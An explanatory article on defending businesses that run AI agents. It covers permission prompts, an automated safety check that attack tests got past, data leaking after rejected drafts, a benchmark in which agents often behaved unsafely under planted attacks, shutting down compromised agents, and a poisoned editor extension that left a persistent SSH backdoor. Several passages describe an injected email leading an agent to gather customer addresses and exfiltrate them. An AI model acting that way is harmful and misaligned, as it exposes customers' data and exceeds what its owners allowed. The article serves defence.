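Many users also turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% had bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Some loosen the controls without realizing it. Zhang and colleagues cite a bug report in which an OpenClaw user chose "always allow" for one harmless command, which allowed the entire command shell. Another user reduced the controls because approvals took 20 to 30 minutes a day.

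The delay from approval prompts can be a bigger problem than the time spent clicking. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says a user can't start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps stopping to ask. At the shop, approving 400 replies a day at 30 seconds each would take more than three hours. An employee who did that every day would probably start to skim the replies.

Auto mode replaces most prompts with an automated check that blocks actions it considers dangerous. On the same 1,053 commands, the check blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught six that it missed, so requiring human approval as well would have raised the total only slightly in this experiment, to 943 (89.6%).

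The check can still fail, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that it works. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the check with attacks designed to get past it. It missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

People may pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject many of those plans for reasons unrelated to security, but they do seem to read them. OpenAI advises companies to show reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because the name of a familiar service isn't enough. The shop could send routine replies automatically and ask an employee to approve only large refunds, with the amount and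 the recipient's account on the screen.

### Why approval can come too late

Approving an outgoing message doesn't protect the private data the agent read to write it. By the time an employee sees the draft, the harness has already sent that data to the model provider as part of the model's context. The harness may also have saved it in a log or in the agent's memory.

Suppose a hostile email leads the agent to look up 200 customers and draft a reply that includes their addresses. The employee notices and rejects the draft. The addresses are still in the agent's context, so the agent could put them in a web request that needs no approval. They could also appear in a later reply if the agent saved them to memory.

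To prevent this, the shop has to apply a limit before the agent reads the records. It could give the agent a credential restricted to one customer, or have the database require approval before the agent opens more than one record. If an employee rejects a suspicious draft, the shop should also end that session and check what the agent saved, instead of just asking for a new draft.

### Noticing that something is wrong

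The owner can revoke access only after someone notices the attack, and the agent's finished work may give no sign of it. *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of harness and model on 328 office tasks, each with a planted attack. The agents did something unsafe, or tried to, in 4,461 of 6,560 runs (68%). They also completed the task in 97% of those unsafe runs, so a user who looked only at the results would have missed nearly all of them. The 68% doesn't apply to ordinary use, because every task contained an attack.

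Owners therefore need records of what the agent did. OpenAI recommends logging who started each task, which tools the agent used, where it sent data, who approved its actions and what changed as a result. Darktrace suggests checking whether the programs an agent starts and the amount of data it sends are normal for that agent. In the Darktrace test, the address was normal, but a 1-gigabyte upload from a coding agent might have stood out.

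### What an owner has to stop

Closing the agent's window may leave much of the attack running. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. A token may keep working after the task ends, and work already in progress may continue after someone revokes the credential. To shut a compromised agent off completely, the owner has to deal with all of the following:

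- The agent's process and any programs it started. These can include database queries. LAMBDA had no way to cancel a single query, and in one of Wang and colleagues' tests, an enormous query left the agent unresponsive for 30 minutes.
- Tokens that services have already issued, which removing the agent's main credential may not cancel.
- Work the agent has passed on, such as requests to other agents, queued jobs and scheduled messages. Another agent may carry out the request under its own credentials.
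- Changes to startup files, including instructions, memory, hooks and scheduled tasks, which can restart the attack.

Revoking an agent's tokens can matter more than stopping its process. Suppose a thief has copied one of the shop's database tokens, which lasts an hour and isn't limited to one customer, and is using it to copy 1,000 records a minute. If the shop stops the agent after ten minutes but doesn't revoke the token, the thief has 10,000 records and enough time to copy the other 40,000. A token that expired after five minutes would have limited the loss to 5,000 records, provided the thief couldn't get another.

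An attack can leave a persistent backdoor behind, as a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension shows. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the tampered version appeared in October 2026 on Open VSX, a marketplace for code-editor extensions. The editor Cursor, which gets its extensions there, offered it for about 11 hours and estimated that it affected at most 5,000 users.

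The extension ran its malicious code as soon as the editor loaded it, before the user asked the agent to do anything. It added the attacker's login key to the computer and opened a connection to the attacker's server. The connection stayed open after the user closed the editor, and the extension also set itself to start again after a reboot. Uninstalling the extension would therefore not have been enough to end the attacker's access.

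The attacker's key worked only if the computer accepted remote logins. A bug often kept the malware from enabling them on Macs, and on most Mac and Windows machines the malware lacked the administrator rights to do so. But the key would have started working if the user later turned on remote logins.

The extension also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. The attacker could use those names to choose which computers to enter first. An owner who found the extension would have to assume that an attacker who logged in could have read the values too.

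### Recovering without restarting the attack

As with Miasma, the shop should disconnect an infected machine and remove the attacker's changes before it replaces any credentials. It also has to decide how much else to shut down.

Shutting down everything at once is the safest choice during an attack, but it also stops legitimate work. OpenAI recommends revoking the smallest set of permissions that contains the problem, which is possible only if the company has prepared for it. If the shop's support agent, accounting software and website all use the same database key, revoking the key stops all three. If each task had its own credential, the shop could revoke the one used to process the hostile email and keep answering other customers.

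Automatic shutdown is faster than waiting for an employee, but a false alarm could interrupt the whole business. OpenAI advises companies to automate only narrow, preapproved responses, such as blocking one destination, and to leave serious or unclear cases to people. It also recommends deciding beforehand who responds and what must happen before the agent can resume work.

Companies should practice these steps before they give an agent broad autonomy. OpenAI suggests one drill with a compromised tool and another with an attempted transfer of sensitive data. The shop could use a fake customer record and a test token. It could then measure how long its staff take to notice the transfer, and check whether the token still works after they report shutting the agent off.
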